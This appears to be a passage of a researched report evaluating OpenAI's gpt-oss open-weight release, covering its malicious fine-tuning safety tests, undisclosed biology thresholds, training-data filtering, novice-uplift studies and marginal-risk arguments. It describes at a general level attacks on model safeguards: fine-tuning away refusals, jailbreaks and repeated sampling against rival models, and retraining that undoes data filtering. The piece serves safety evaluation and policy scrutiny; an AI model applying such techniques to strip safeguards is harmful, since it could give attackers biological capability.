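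Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, said that OpenAI had acted "as responsibly as one could in practice expect". He contrasted the company with Meta and DeepSeek, which in his view publish weights without visibly considering what malicious fine-tuning could do to them. He considers such fine-tuning a mandatory part of safety testing for an open model.

Mowshowitz also liked OpenAI's decision rule, which required that the model stay below High and not make the existing situation substantially worse. OpenAI applied both limits to the maliciously fine-tuned version rather than the one it released. He approved of this on the condition that OpenAI would have withheld the model if the results had been different, which outsiders cannot verify from a test the model passed.

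Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for consulting outside experts "throughout". METR describes a more limited consultation, with one round of recommendations on an early draft and a later report on which ones OpenAI had adopted. Although Mowshowitz praised the testing, he called the release a huge mistake, mainly because he expected competitors to learn from the models.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, examined the biology results in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) He was glad that OpenAI had sought outside feedback and said the experts did not seem cherry-picked. He was also reasonably happy with the evaluations and how OpenAI presented the data. He was unsure about the quality of the elicitation but thought it was reasonable for a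 low to moderate effort.

Greenblatt was less satisfied with what the consultation covered. He suspected that the experts were mostly happy with the quality of the tests after OpenAI's changes, but he could not tell what they thought of OpenAI's overall interpretation. He himself did not believe the tests ruled out High, and he suggested that companies in future also ask experts about the interpretation. METR partly answered his question in an account published about two months later. OpenAI had asked METR about the method, not the risk, and METR still had concerns about how OpenAI made its thresholds measurable.

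One commenter on Greenblatt's post welcomed OpenAI's acknowledgement that filtering the training data was part of its approach to safety. But they complained that OpenAI had left out details, such as how much data it had removed, that anyone would need to judge how well the filtering worked. They thought a company could disclose far more about its filtering without giving away trade secrets.

### The dropped promise to test fine-tuned versions

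Adler also complained that OpenAI had not kept an earlier commitment to test all its frontier models this rigorously, a commitment no other leading AI company had made. He wrote that OpenAI quietly removed the commitment a few weeks after he called attention to the failure.

The first version of OpenAI's policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), called for fine-tuning models for dangerous capabilities and evaluating the results at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled. In the version of 15 April 2025, OpenAI still promises to test a variant of each model that almost never refuses. But it now says that testers should tailor their methods to the access an attacker is likely to have, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do "if the weights will be released". The change log lists twelve key changes, including more detail on elicitation, but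 doesn't mention the narrower commitment to fine-tuning, so Adler's word "quietly" is fair.

It is harder to establish that OpenAI had broken the promise before removing it. Adler had argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies underestimate the risks of their models if they never test versions trained for a dangerous task, such as designing new biological weapons. He called OpenAI's commitment "truly laudable" but said only that public reports did not make clear that OpenAI was following through. By August 2025 he stated as fact that it had not. He based the earlier assessment on published documents, so OpenAI may have run tests without reporting them.

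A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, for its article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was never clear what the company had promised or whether it had kept its promises.

When the new framework came out, Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" but said he was happy overall to see it updated (Fortune, 2025). Other commentators praised its clearer risk categories. That April, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that "our safety practices continue to be really rigorous" and referred it to the updated framework. The spokesperson was answering a question about a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, so the reply does not address Adler's point about fine-tuning.

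One argument for the narrower rule is that testing a retrained version of a closed model may exaggerate the danger, because an attacker who can only use the model through OpenAI's website or paid interface usually cannot retrain it as thoroughly as OpenAI can. If OpenAI starts to let customers fine-tune a model, the framework can require a new assessment.

Supporters of the broader rule think companies should know the worst case anyway. One commenter on Adler's post, who helped start work on dangerous-capability tests in 2022, recalled warning then that the tests would be "worse than useless" if they never included fine-tuning. Colleagues assured him that it would come eventually. Another commenter pointed out that fine-tuning alone would not reveal a model's full potential, because people keep building better software around models after release. Mowshowitz thought fine-tuning was also "very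 worth doing" on closed models and hoped it would become the gold standard for testing them. OpenAI had already tried its malicious fine-tuning method on at least one closed model, o4-mini.

The narrower rule made no difference for gpt-oss, however, because OpenAI planned to publish the weights. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

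## Whether the tests rule out dangerous biological capability

OpenAI rated gpt-oss below High in biology mainly because of two results. Even after malicious fine-tuning, the model scored lower on most tests than o3, which OpenAI had also rated below High, and it did much worse than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols.

That reasoning holds only if OpenAI was right about o3, if a model that troubleshoots worse than an expert is of little use to a novice, and if a real attacker could not get much more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI's researchers did. Greenblatt accepted the scores but doubted the rating. Other readers thought the scores exaggerated what the model could do outside a benchmark. Two experiments with novices, both published in February 2026, have since tested part of the question directly.

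### The unpublished threshold

OpenAI has never published the scores at which it would rate a model High. METR raised the matter again after reading the finished paper, and OpenAI replied that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. Preregistering thresholds means fixing them before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust them to fit. But OpenAI did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

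METR pointed out that preregistration is worth less if a company writes new thresholds for every model, because the company keeps much of its freedom to choose them. METR would prefer companies to publish their thresholds and keep them unchanged between releases, or at least to show any changes to the public or outside reviewers before running the tests that use them.

OpenAI also says it reached its rating through a "holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, available safeguards and other factors. The Preparedness Framework allows this, and some judgement is hard to avoid because no test score translates directly into a novice's chance of making a pathogen. But a company that can overrule its thresholds has not really committed itself to them. Outsiders cannot tell whether gpt-oss fell below a fixed number or whether OpenAI's staff weighed the evidence and judged it weak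 enough.

The tacit knowledge test places either all the models OpenAI tested or none of them at expert level, depending on the baseline. Every model, including gpt-oss before any malicious fine-tuning, beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63%, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%.

Wallace and colleagues give only a consensus baseline for the tacit knowledge test, although they use the 80th-percentile expert for ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. If they had used the individual expert throughout, gpt-oss would have beaten the baseline on tacit knowledge and fallen short on the two troubleshooting tests. METR seems to have used the individual expert when it said that o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests. METR does not name the three, but if they include tacit knowledge, it must have meant the individual expert, because o3's score in the paper is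 about three points below the consensus.

By that count, o3 would reach the High threshold if a model had to beat the experts on most tests, but not if it had to beat them on every test. OpenAI has not said which baselines a model has to exceed.

### Expert scores and help to novices

OpenAI defines High by what a novice gains from a model, but the expert baselines measure whether the model is as good as a specialist. Test scores for the model alone cannot show how much it would help a novice. Someone who could answer almost no troubleshooting questions alone might still benefit from the retrained gpt-oss, which got roughly one in four right, but might also lose weeks following wrong answers they could not recognise.

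In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI models helped biology novices solve difficult written and computer-based problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Some participants could use models, including o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet without AI also had scores on four of the tests, and the novices with models beat them on three.

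These results bear on gpt-oss because the tests included SecureBio's four, on which the retrained model had performed about as well as o3. The virology test consists of troubleshooting questions. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on it, while novices with models scored 28%. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% by themselves. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that models alone often beat the novices using them, and concluded that the participants were not using the models to their full potential.

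The study has weaknesses. Only ten people, from fields such as English and philosophy, took the multiple-choice and short written tests, and some participants had experience of evaluating or prompting language models, which most novices lack. Everyone also knew whether they had access to AI. But the large effect makes it hard to argue that a model must outperform experts before it can help novices, at least with written problems. That help may not carry over to laboratory work.

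### Whether o3 was below High

Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 25% chance that, in retrospect, gpt-oss would be well described as meeting OpenAI's High threshold, and a 35% chance for o3. So he thought OpenAI was probably right that both models fell below the threshold, but he was far from certain about o3, the model OpenAI had compared gpt-oss against.

Judging by his figures, the comparison with o3 also did little to reassure him. Scoring slightly below o3 is good evidence of safety only for someone who is already confident that o3 is safe. Suppose that gpt-oss could be High only if the stronger o3 was High too. Then, if o3 was High, the chance that gpt-oss was as well would be 25 divided by 35, or about 70%.

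Greenblatt had explained his doubts about o3 in an earlier post, which also covered Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. All three outperformed expert virologists on SecureBio's virology test, which he thought was perhaps the best available measure of the most relevant ability. METR (2026) reports that o3 outperformed 94% of the experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Greenblatt knew of no public test that ruled out dangerous capability in these models. The closest was a trial at Anthropic in which people drafted a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, but Anthropic had published few details and had not run it on o3.

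Greenblatt wanted companies to state their uncertainty, ideally as a number, and to let independent experts examine the evidence and publish their own view. He acknowledged that he was not a specialist in some of the relevant fields and that much of his understanding was second-hand. One commenter replied that the companies had good reason to set their thresholds high, and that the tests failed to support the companies' claims mostly because of flaws in the tests. This only partly answers Greenblatt, who did not claim that the models were probably dangerous.

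As a precaution, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High. It could defend treating gpt-oss differently by pointing out that gpt-oss was weaker than o3, while ChatGPT agent was more capable than o3. Even so, a 25% chance that gpt-oss met the High threshold would be hard to ignore under a policy of treating a model as High when in doubt.

### What a better attacker could add

OpenAI gave gpt-oss specialist training in biology but tested o3 without it. Despite this advantage, gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on most tests. The remaining doubt is whether someone could improve gpt-oss much further than OpenAI did.

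Wallace and colleagues describe three reasons they may not have reached the model's full potential. Their training data was small and had gaps. They gave the model only basic tools, a browser or a terminal, whereas other researchers have improved results by having one model delegate work to several others or by adding specialist software. They also used only reinforcement learning for the further training. They suspect that many harmful capabilities depend more on combining knowledge than on reasoning, so an attacker might gain more by resuming the original kind of training, on large amounts of text, with the filtered documents put back.

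Using more computing power on each biology question had not improved performance. METR had asked for plots of how extra computing power affected performance in both biology and cybersecurity, and noted that OpenAI provided them for one evaluation.

How much this matters depends on the size of the gap an attacker would have to close. On ProtocolQA, the retrained model would need to answer about 28 more questions correctly, out of 108, to reach 54%, and about 15 more to reach the median expert. OpenAI's own targeted training added about two correct answers. Better tools might help, but the gain would have to be far larger than any OpenAI saw. On TroubleshootingBench, the gap to the strong individual expert is only five or six questions out of 52, so that result is less secure. Wallace and colleagues warn that some of their confidence intervals are several percentage points wide.

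Most of the test questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, so an attacker could make the model better at a real task without improving its ProtocolQA score, or raise the score without making the model more dangerous.

### How much protection came from filtering the training data

If OpenAI's filtering had kept hazardous knowledge out of gpt-oss, that would be a reason for confidence beyond the test scores. To remove dangerous material, OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters. According to Wallace and colleagues, the company also cut several biology datasets to about half their usual share of the training text.

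To see what reducing gpt-oss's biology data had achieved, the researchers compared the model with o4-mini, which is about as good on general benchmarks but did not have its biology data reduced in the same way. They trained o4-mini to stop refusing, using the same data as for gpt-oss, and expected it to do better in biology, but the two models performed about equally.

Wallace and colleagues concluded from this that filtering had not brought an easy gain in safety, and that attackers might not gain quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text. The second conclusion is more reassuring, but it seems to conflict with their warning that restoring the filtered documents could make the model more capable. The explanation may be that the comparison mainly tests the effect of halving ordinary biology data, rather than the effect of removing the most hazardous documents, which OpenAI may also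 have filtered out of o4-mini's training data.

Greenblatt guessed that the filtering had done very little, though he put the chance of a big effect at 40%. He would have expected a serious filter to remove enough virology to substantially lower the model's score on SecureBio's virology test, and he saw no sign of such a drop.

Other researchers have shown that much stricter filtering can work, at least in small models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), released the same month as gpt-oss, describes several models of 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of words related to biological threats, about 8% of the total. The resulting models did as well as an unfiltered one on other subjects. They scored at chance on proxy questions for dangerous biological knowledge when they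 had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, while attackers can usually undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps. But each attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. Willison's estimate for gpt-oss implies a price of $2 to $11 an hour for the slightly older H100, and at that rate each attack would cost about $70 to $370. The attacker in OpenAI's study has a seven-figure budget, so these results are weak evidence that filtering would stop such an attacker.

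Filtering also did not stop the models from using dangerous information when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. An additional safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics, blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. The malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss was an attack of this type, since OpenAI retrained the model and gave it a browser. O'Brien and colleagues argue that search is less of a worry because someone who can find the information that way may not need the model.

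Later work suggests why OpenAI's milder approach may have achieved so little. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a substitute for dangerous subjects and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole documents, the largest model was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. When they instead removed individual medical words and passages wherever these occurred, it was only about as good as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Models can learn a subject from fragments inside otherwise unrelated documents, so halving the number of biology texts still leaves plenty to learn from.

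The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but gpt-oss-120b is more than sixty times bigger than the largest model in that experiment. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also trained a model against medical text while it learned from a filtered collection. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. None of these methods was available to OpenAI as a proven safeguard for a model the size of gpt-oss.

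OpenAI's scores measure the finished model, so uncertainty about the filter does not undermine them. It does affect how much more dangerous attackers could make gpt-oss. If the filter worked, they could restore what OpenAI removed. If it did not, there is less to restore, but the filter also provides no extra protection.

### Signs that the benchmarks flatter the model

Some people who tried gpt-oss in its first days thought the worry about its biology scores was misplaced, because they found the model much worse than they would expect from those scores. One commenter on Greenblatt's post called it very "benchmaxxed", or optimised for benchmarks at the expense of general usefulness. The commenter wrote that the larger gpt-oss ranked below o4-mini and the largest Qwen models on unusual or private tests, and sometimes below Qwen models with about 30 billion parameters. The commenter also said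 it made things up so often that they saw next to no risk from it. Greenblatt replied that this was plausible, since he had looked only at the published evaluations, but that many competing open models were probably overfitted to benchmarks too.

A longer comment on Mowshowitz's coverage made a similar complaint. The writer had used both model sizes and found them unreliable and strikingly lacking in world knowledge. Asked who Mowshowitz was, gpt-oss-120b described a board game reviewer with a made-up doctorate and a made-up game credited to him, while a Qwen model's answer was broadly right. The writer also found that small changes in prompt format could produce gibberish, and predicted that the model would be hard to fine-tune in practice.

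These are impressions from a few users, and Mowshowitz noted reports that many people had configured the models incorrectly at first, which could explain some of the bad results. But OpenAI's evidence partly supports these impressions. The model scored low on short factual questions, which fits the complaint about its knowledge, and SecureBio found it less reliable than o3 on longer tasks. Wallace and colleagues list hallucination, the tendency to state false things confidently, among the factors their scores may miss.

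TroubleshootingBench is evidence against the claim that the biology scores come only from benchmark training. Its protocols had never appeared online, yet gpt-oss did significantly better on it than the other open-weight models, both before and after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's researchers also retrained the model without lowering its general benchmark scores. But they had OpenAI's own training system, and an ordinary developer might still find retraining as difficult as the commenter predicted.

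A commenter on Greenblatt's post who had laboratory experience made another criticism, which applies to every model. They argued that written tests miss skills such as holding a pipette without contaminating a sample, or knowing how hard to press when crushing cells. These skills are hard to write down, and so hard to test in writing. The commenter therefore thought that nobody really knew how much biological risk these models posed.

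### A trial with novices in the laboratory

While OpenAI was preparing and releasing gpt-oss, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues were running the kind of experiment this commenter wanted, which they reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked, which is close to the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's definition of High. Earlier laboratory studies had been short or had involved ten people or fewer.

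Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the tasks was one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and the people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

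The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were switched off. They initially included Claude Opus 4, the Gemini 2.5 series, o3 and o4-mini, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added in August. Participants could not use gpt-oss, but they could use the model OpenAI had compared it with.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first success rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval includes effects ranging from a cut of about three quarters in the success rate to an increase from 6.6% to about 17%. The trial therefore does not support the idea that these models give novices the skills of a virologist, but it cannot rule out a doubling of novices' success rate.

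The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. In the four later tasks, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed each of 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

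After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62 and roughly an 85% probability that the effect is positive. The main result has the same upper limit, but it is based on observed completion of all three core tasks, while the pooled estimate is a prediction for a single typical task. The pooled estimate deserves less weight because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

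Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Their participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never showed a model a picture of their work. A more skilled user, or one with specialist biology software built around a model, might do better. This limits what can be inferred from the trial about a retrained gpt-oss, although OpenAI's biology training added little to the model's scores. In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised separate, partly simplified tasks.

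### Why the models did not help more

The trial and the study by Zhang and colleagues used many of the same models but reached very different results. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that text conveys badly. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see how things are done.

Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models often quickly produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". People using AI asked for their first materials sooner than the other group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported an analysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND of the participants'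 conversations. It found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, including on which DNA fragments to use, and that models from 2026 were more accurate.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people put too much faith in the difficulty of laboratory work. They say the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. The trial offers some support for this, because more than half of the novices without AI learned to keep human cells alive over several generations, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. But very few went on to complete the full sequence.

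If wrong advice was a large part of the problem, tests such as ProtocolQA are more relevant to novices than they first appear, because they measure whether a model can tell someone what went wrong. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3 on those tests, so a novice relying on it in 2025 would probably have fared no better than the people in the trial. That supports OpenAI's rating, but the protection lasts only while the model's advice stays poor, and anyone with the weights can keep trying to improve that advice.

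## Whether it matters that comparable open models already existed

OpenAI also had an argument for releasing gpt-oss that did not depend on the High threshold. In the model card, it concluded that the release would not "significantly advance the frontier" of biological capabilities in open models, because another company's open model already scored about as well on most tests. If that is right, gpt-oss gave attackers little that they could not already get from a Chinese model.

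### Marginal and absolute risk

OpenAI's argument is about marginal risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines marginal risk as the difference in risk relative to a baseline, and absolute risk as the total amount. A release can add little marginal risk even when absolute risk is already high. Manheim was also reasoning about marginal risk when he compared gpt-oss with existing unmonitored models.

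The marginal risk of gpt-oss depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, the world without modern AI systems, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently say which they use. OpenAI used both for gpt-oss. Its definition of High compares a model with the tools of 2021, but to judge whether gpt-oss advanced the frontier, OpenAI compared it with the open models of summer 2025.

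There is a good case for the second comparison. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that a model that merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk. It also says that most evaluations of open models still do not systematically compare them with such baselines, so OpenAI did more than usual.

Wallace and colleagues gave the comparison with existing open models more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, on the grounds that a developer cannot meaningfully intervene after publishing weights. But the permanence of a release is also a reason to give the comparison less weight, because a published model becomes part of the baseline for every later release.

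### The scores, test by test

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The percentage scores below come from the main biology chart by Wallace and colleagues. The first column shows gpt-oss with its refusals removed and no browser, and the second shows it after the full malicious fine-tuning, with a browser. The other models had no browser.

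| Test | gpt-oss, refusals removed | gpt-oss, full MFT | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen 3 Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gryphon Free Response | 62.5 | 71.5 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 |
| Tacit knowledge | 67.0 | 75.7 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 |
| ProtocolQA | 22.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.7 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 |

On Gryphon Free Response, a set of long written questions about creating a biological threat, DeepSeek and Qwen scored slightly higher than the retrained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues reported that all three rival models scored within the margin of error. When models refused to answer, the researchers used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get responses.

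On the tacit knowledge test, gpt-oss scored about one point higher than Kimi K2 and seven points higher than DeepSeek. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes both models as comparable with gpt-oss on this test, but the description fits Kimi K2 much better.

On ProtocolQA, gpt-oss led DeepSeek by 4.4 points, or about five questions out of 108, which Wallace and colleagues call "slightly better".

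Its clearest lead was on TroubleshootingBench, where it was ahead of all three rivals by a statistically significant margin even before malicious fine-tuning. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the lead, but the lead may or may not be a "significant" advance in the sense of OpenAI's release question, for which OpenAI published no figure.

On SecureBio's four automated tests, gpt-oss also scored on average about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. In SecureBio's wider assessment, the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek. OpenAI cautions that the browsing software used with DeepSeek made that comparison less certain.

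The argument covers only biology. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues used o3 as their only baseline, so their results do not show how gpt-oss compared with other open models.

### Two rivals that appeared during the assessment

At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking after SecureBio, the outside assessor, had finished its analysis. OpenAI then ran follow-up comparisons itself and concluded that the new models were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. SecureBio had found gpt-oss ahead of the best open model it tested, so OpenAI's claim that the release would not significantly advance the frontier relied on the company's own later tests.

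Including the new models cut gpt-oss's lead on tacit knowledge from seven points over DeepSeek to about one over Kimi K2. But DeepSeek was still the strongest rival on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, so gpt-oss's leads there did not change. Its scores on these two tests were the main reason it stayed below High. OpenAI was most reassured by gpt-oss's weakness in the same skill where it was furthest ahead of other open models.

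### How testing the rivals less thoroughly affects the comparison

OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune the other models or give them the same tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimate what an attacker could get from those models. They did test Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product that appeared to be built on DeepSeek R1, as a rough guide to what browsing adds to an open model.

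gpt-oss looks much less impressive without a browser or extra biology training. It scored below all three rivals on Gryphon Free Response and tacit knowledge and just below DeepSeek on ProtocolQA, though some of these gaps are small enough to be noise. It kept a clear lead only on TroubleshootingBench. The unequal treatment therefore favoured gpt-oss, which strengthens OpenAI's claim that the model added little on most tests.

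Malicious fine-tuning does not fully explain gpt-oss's lead over DeepSeek on TroubleshootingBench, because it raised gpt-oss's score by only 2.7 points. If it had raised DeepSeek's score by the same amount, DeepSeek would have scored about 21%, still more than four points behind.

OpenAI did not test the other open models with browsing, so their published scores may understate the absolute risk. Browsing raised gpt-oss's tacit knowledge score by more than eight points. An equal gain would have taken Kimi K2 to about 83%, above the experts' consensus score of 80%, though a model that already scores well may not gain as much. If the published scores do understate the other models' abilities, gpt-oss added less risk than the scores suggest, but the models already available were more dangerous.

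### A possible jump, in a smaller model

Mowshowitz was not convinced that the advance was small. He reproduced one of OpenAI's charts and wrote that it looked to him like "a potentially substantial jump", though he acknowledged that the difference was less prominent on other tests.

TroubleshootingBench gives this reading the most support. The best rival open model scored 18 points below the strong individual expert's 36.4%, while the retrained gpt-oss scored less than 11 points below it. One release therefore closed about two-fifths of the gap between open models and that expert, but this amounted to only about four more correct answers out of 52. Whether the jump is substantial depends on how the score relates to real laboratory work, which nobody has measured.

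Mowshowitz also pointed out that gpt-oss is much smaller and cheaper to run than its rivals. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters. The Qwen model, which he presumed was the largest version, has 235 billion and uses 22 billion at a time, while gpt-oss uses about 5 billion. Even at four bits per parameter, Kimi K2 would need about 500 GB of memory, which requires at least seven 80 GB processors, while gpt-oss needs one.

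He was unsure whether this matters for malicious use. Needing a larger model would hardly hinder the attacker in OpenAI's study, who has a seven-figure budget. It would matter more to someone with one machine who wants to work unobserved, because a company that hosts a large model can see its users' requests. A smaller model is also cheaper to retrain. Wallace and colleagues say their comparison leaves out factors such as how easy a model is to run and fine-tune, so models with equal scores may pose different risks.

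### How small advances add up

Mowshowitz objected more broadly to OpenAI's decision rule. In his view, OpenAI had made a smaller, cheaper and more effective model and released it because it was not *too much* more effective than what was already available, "and that process can then repeat". Critics often compare this to a ratchet, which turns in only one direction.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose experts could rate the biological danger of every open model from 0 to 100 and agreed that nobody should publish a model above 60. The most dangerous open model scores 41. Every developer follows a rule that a new release may score at most 3 points above the current highest, and each new model scores 2 points above it.

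| Release (invented example) | Danger score | Increase over previous highest | "No significant advance" test | Absolute limit of 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 41 | | | Below |
| 1 | 43 | 2 | Passes | Below |
| 2 | 45 | 2 | Passes | Below |
| 9 | 59 | 2 | Passes | Below |
| 10 | 61 | 2 | Passes | Above |

All ten releases pass because the developers update the baseline after each one, yet together they raise the score by 20 points and cross the limit. If the developers had kept 41 as a fixed baseline, with the same 3-point allowance, the second release would have failed.

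Measurement error makes the problem worse. With confidence intervals as wide as some of those in OpenAI's study, a developer might not be able to detect a two-point advance. Ten developers in a row could each truthfully report that their model was indistinguishable from the previous one.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar case against marginal risk in general. A developer can pass a marginal risk test by taking smaller steps, without slowing its overall pace. Risk also grows faster when there are more developers. If ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, the total rises by 10%. The post suggests that a limit on the *rate* of increase would make more sense for a company acting alone, but its author had not seen anyone propose one.

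The post also questions how small the marginal risk from a leading company is. It counts three to ten frontier developers, so a naive estimate would put one developer's share at a third to a tenth of the total risk. If the total is unacceptable, as the author believes it is for human extinction, a tenth of it may be too. This argument applies more directly to frontier AI development than to a single model like gpt-oss, whose contribution OpenAI tried to measure.

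Before gpt-oss, the *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) had warned of a "boiling frog" scenario in which developers keep adding minor marginal risks until they release an unacceptably dangerous technology. It recommended comparing marginal risk with a fixed risk tolerance.

Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about their own method. They write that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of open releases could push capabilities to High or Critical "even without any clear step change improvements".

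### OpenAI's absolute limit

OpenAI also required gpt-oss to stay below High, which is the kind of limit that would stop the tenth release in the example. The ratchet objection is therefore weaker against OpenAI's full decision rule than against the comparison with other open models alone. Mowshowitz approved of the full rule but worried about how OpenAI would define a substantial advance.

An absolute limit works only if the company can tell when a model has reached it and then keeps to it. Outsiders cannot check this while OpenAI keeps its threshold for High private, as METR complained. The Preparedness Framework also makes an exception when a competitor has already released a High system, which brings marginal risk back into what looks like an absolute rule. GovAI describes similar provisions at several companies.

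OpenAI would find it hard to use that exception for open weights, because it requires safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and users could remove OpenAI's safeguards. But the exception shows that competitors' releases can affect even OpenAI's policy for dangerous models.

Greenblatt agreed that OpenAI's tests were fairly strong evidence that gpt-oss gave little more biological help than other open models. But he thought the overall risk from models this capable was more relevant, because he wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. If every company asks only whether its model adds much risk beyond what competitors' models already pose, no company has to ask whether the total risk is acceptable. Greenblatt's approach would require OpenAI to estimate the harm that models like gpt-oss could do, even if several already existed.

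### Whether one company's restraint would help

The obvious reply is that OpenAI cannot lower the absolute risk by itself, because attackers could still have downloaded Kimi K2, Qwen or DeepSeek if it had withheld gpt-oss. Mowshowitz conceded much of this, writing that if Meta and the Chinese companies are going to release their models regardless, the difference OpenAI makes does not matter because it does not cause further releases. He thought a rule against any improvement at all would have to be a norm that other developers also followed.

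The LessWrong post regards this as the problem with marginal reasoning. Each company's excuse depends on the others continuing to behave as they do. The post mainly objects to making such reasoning normal practice, because developers ought to coordinate so that none builds an unacceptably dangerous system. It places less blame on individual developers for considering what others have done.

The two positions are compatible. Restraint by OpenAI would do little if no other developer changed course, but it could matter if it made a common standard easier to establish. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much influence OpenAI has. It probably had little over Chinese developers, but as a leading American company it could affect what regulators and other Western laboratories considered acceptable.

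According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, and later Chinese models overtook it. Withholding gpt-oss therefore probably would not have kept its level of capability out of public hands for long. The evidence is not conclusive, because some later developers may have learned from gpt-oss.

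The sequence of releases also looks like the one critics had warned about, with more capable models repeatedly replacing the previous baseline. Transformer called OpenAI's approach a "moving target" and noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba did not present comparable evaluations. But a company that publishes no such evaluation does not need a marginal-risk argument to justify its release. Competition can keep raising the baseline even if no company makes that argument, so persuading OpenAI to abandon marginal comparisons would not have stopped the rise.

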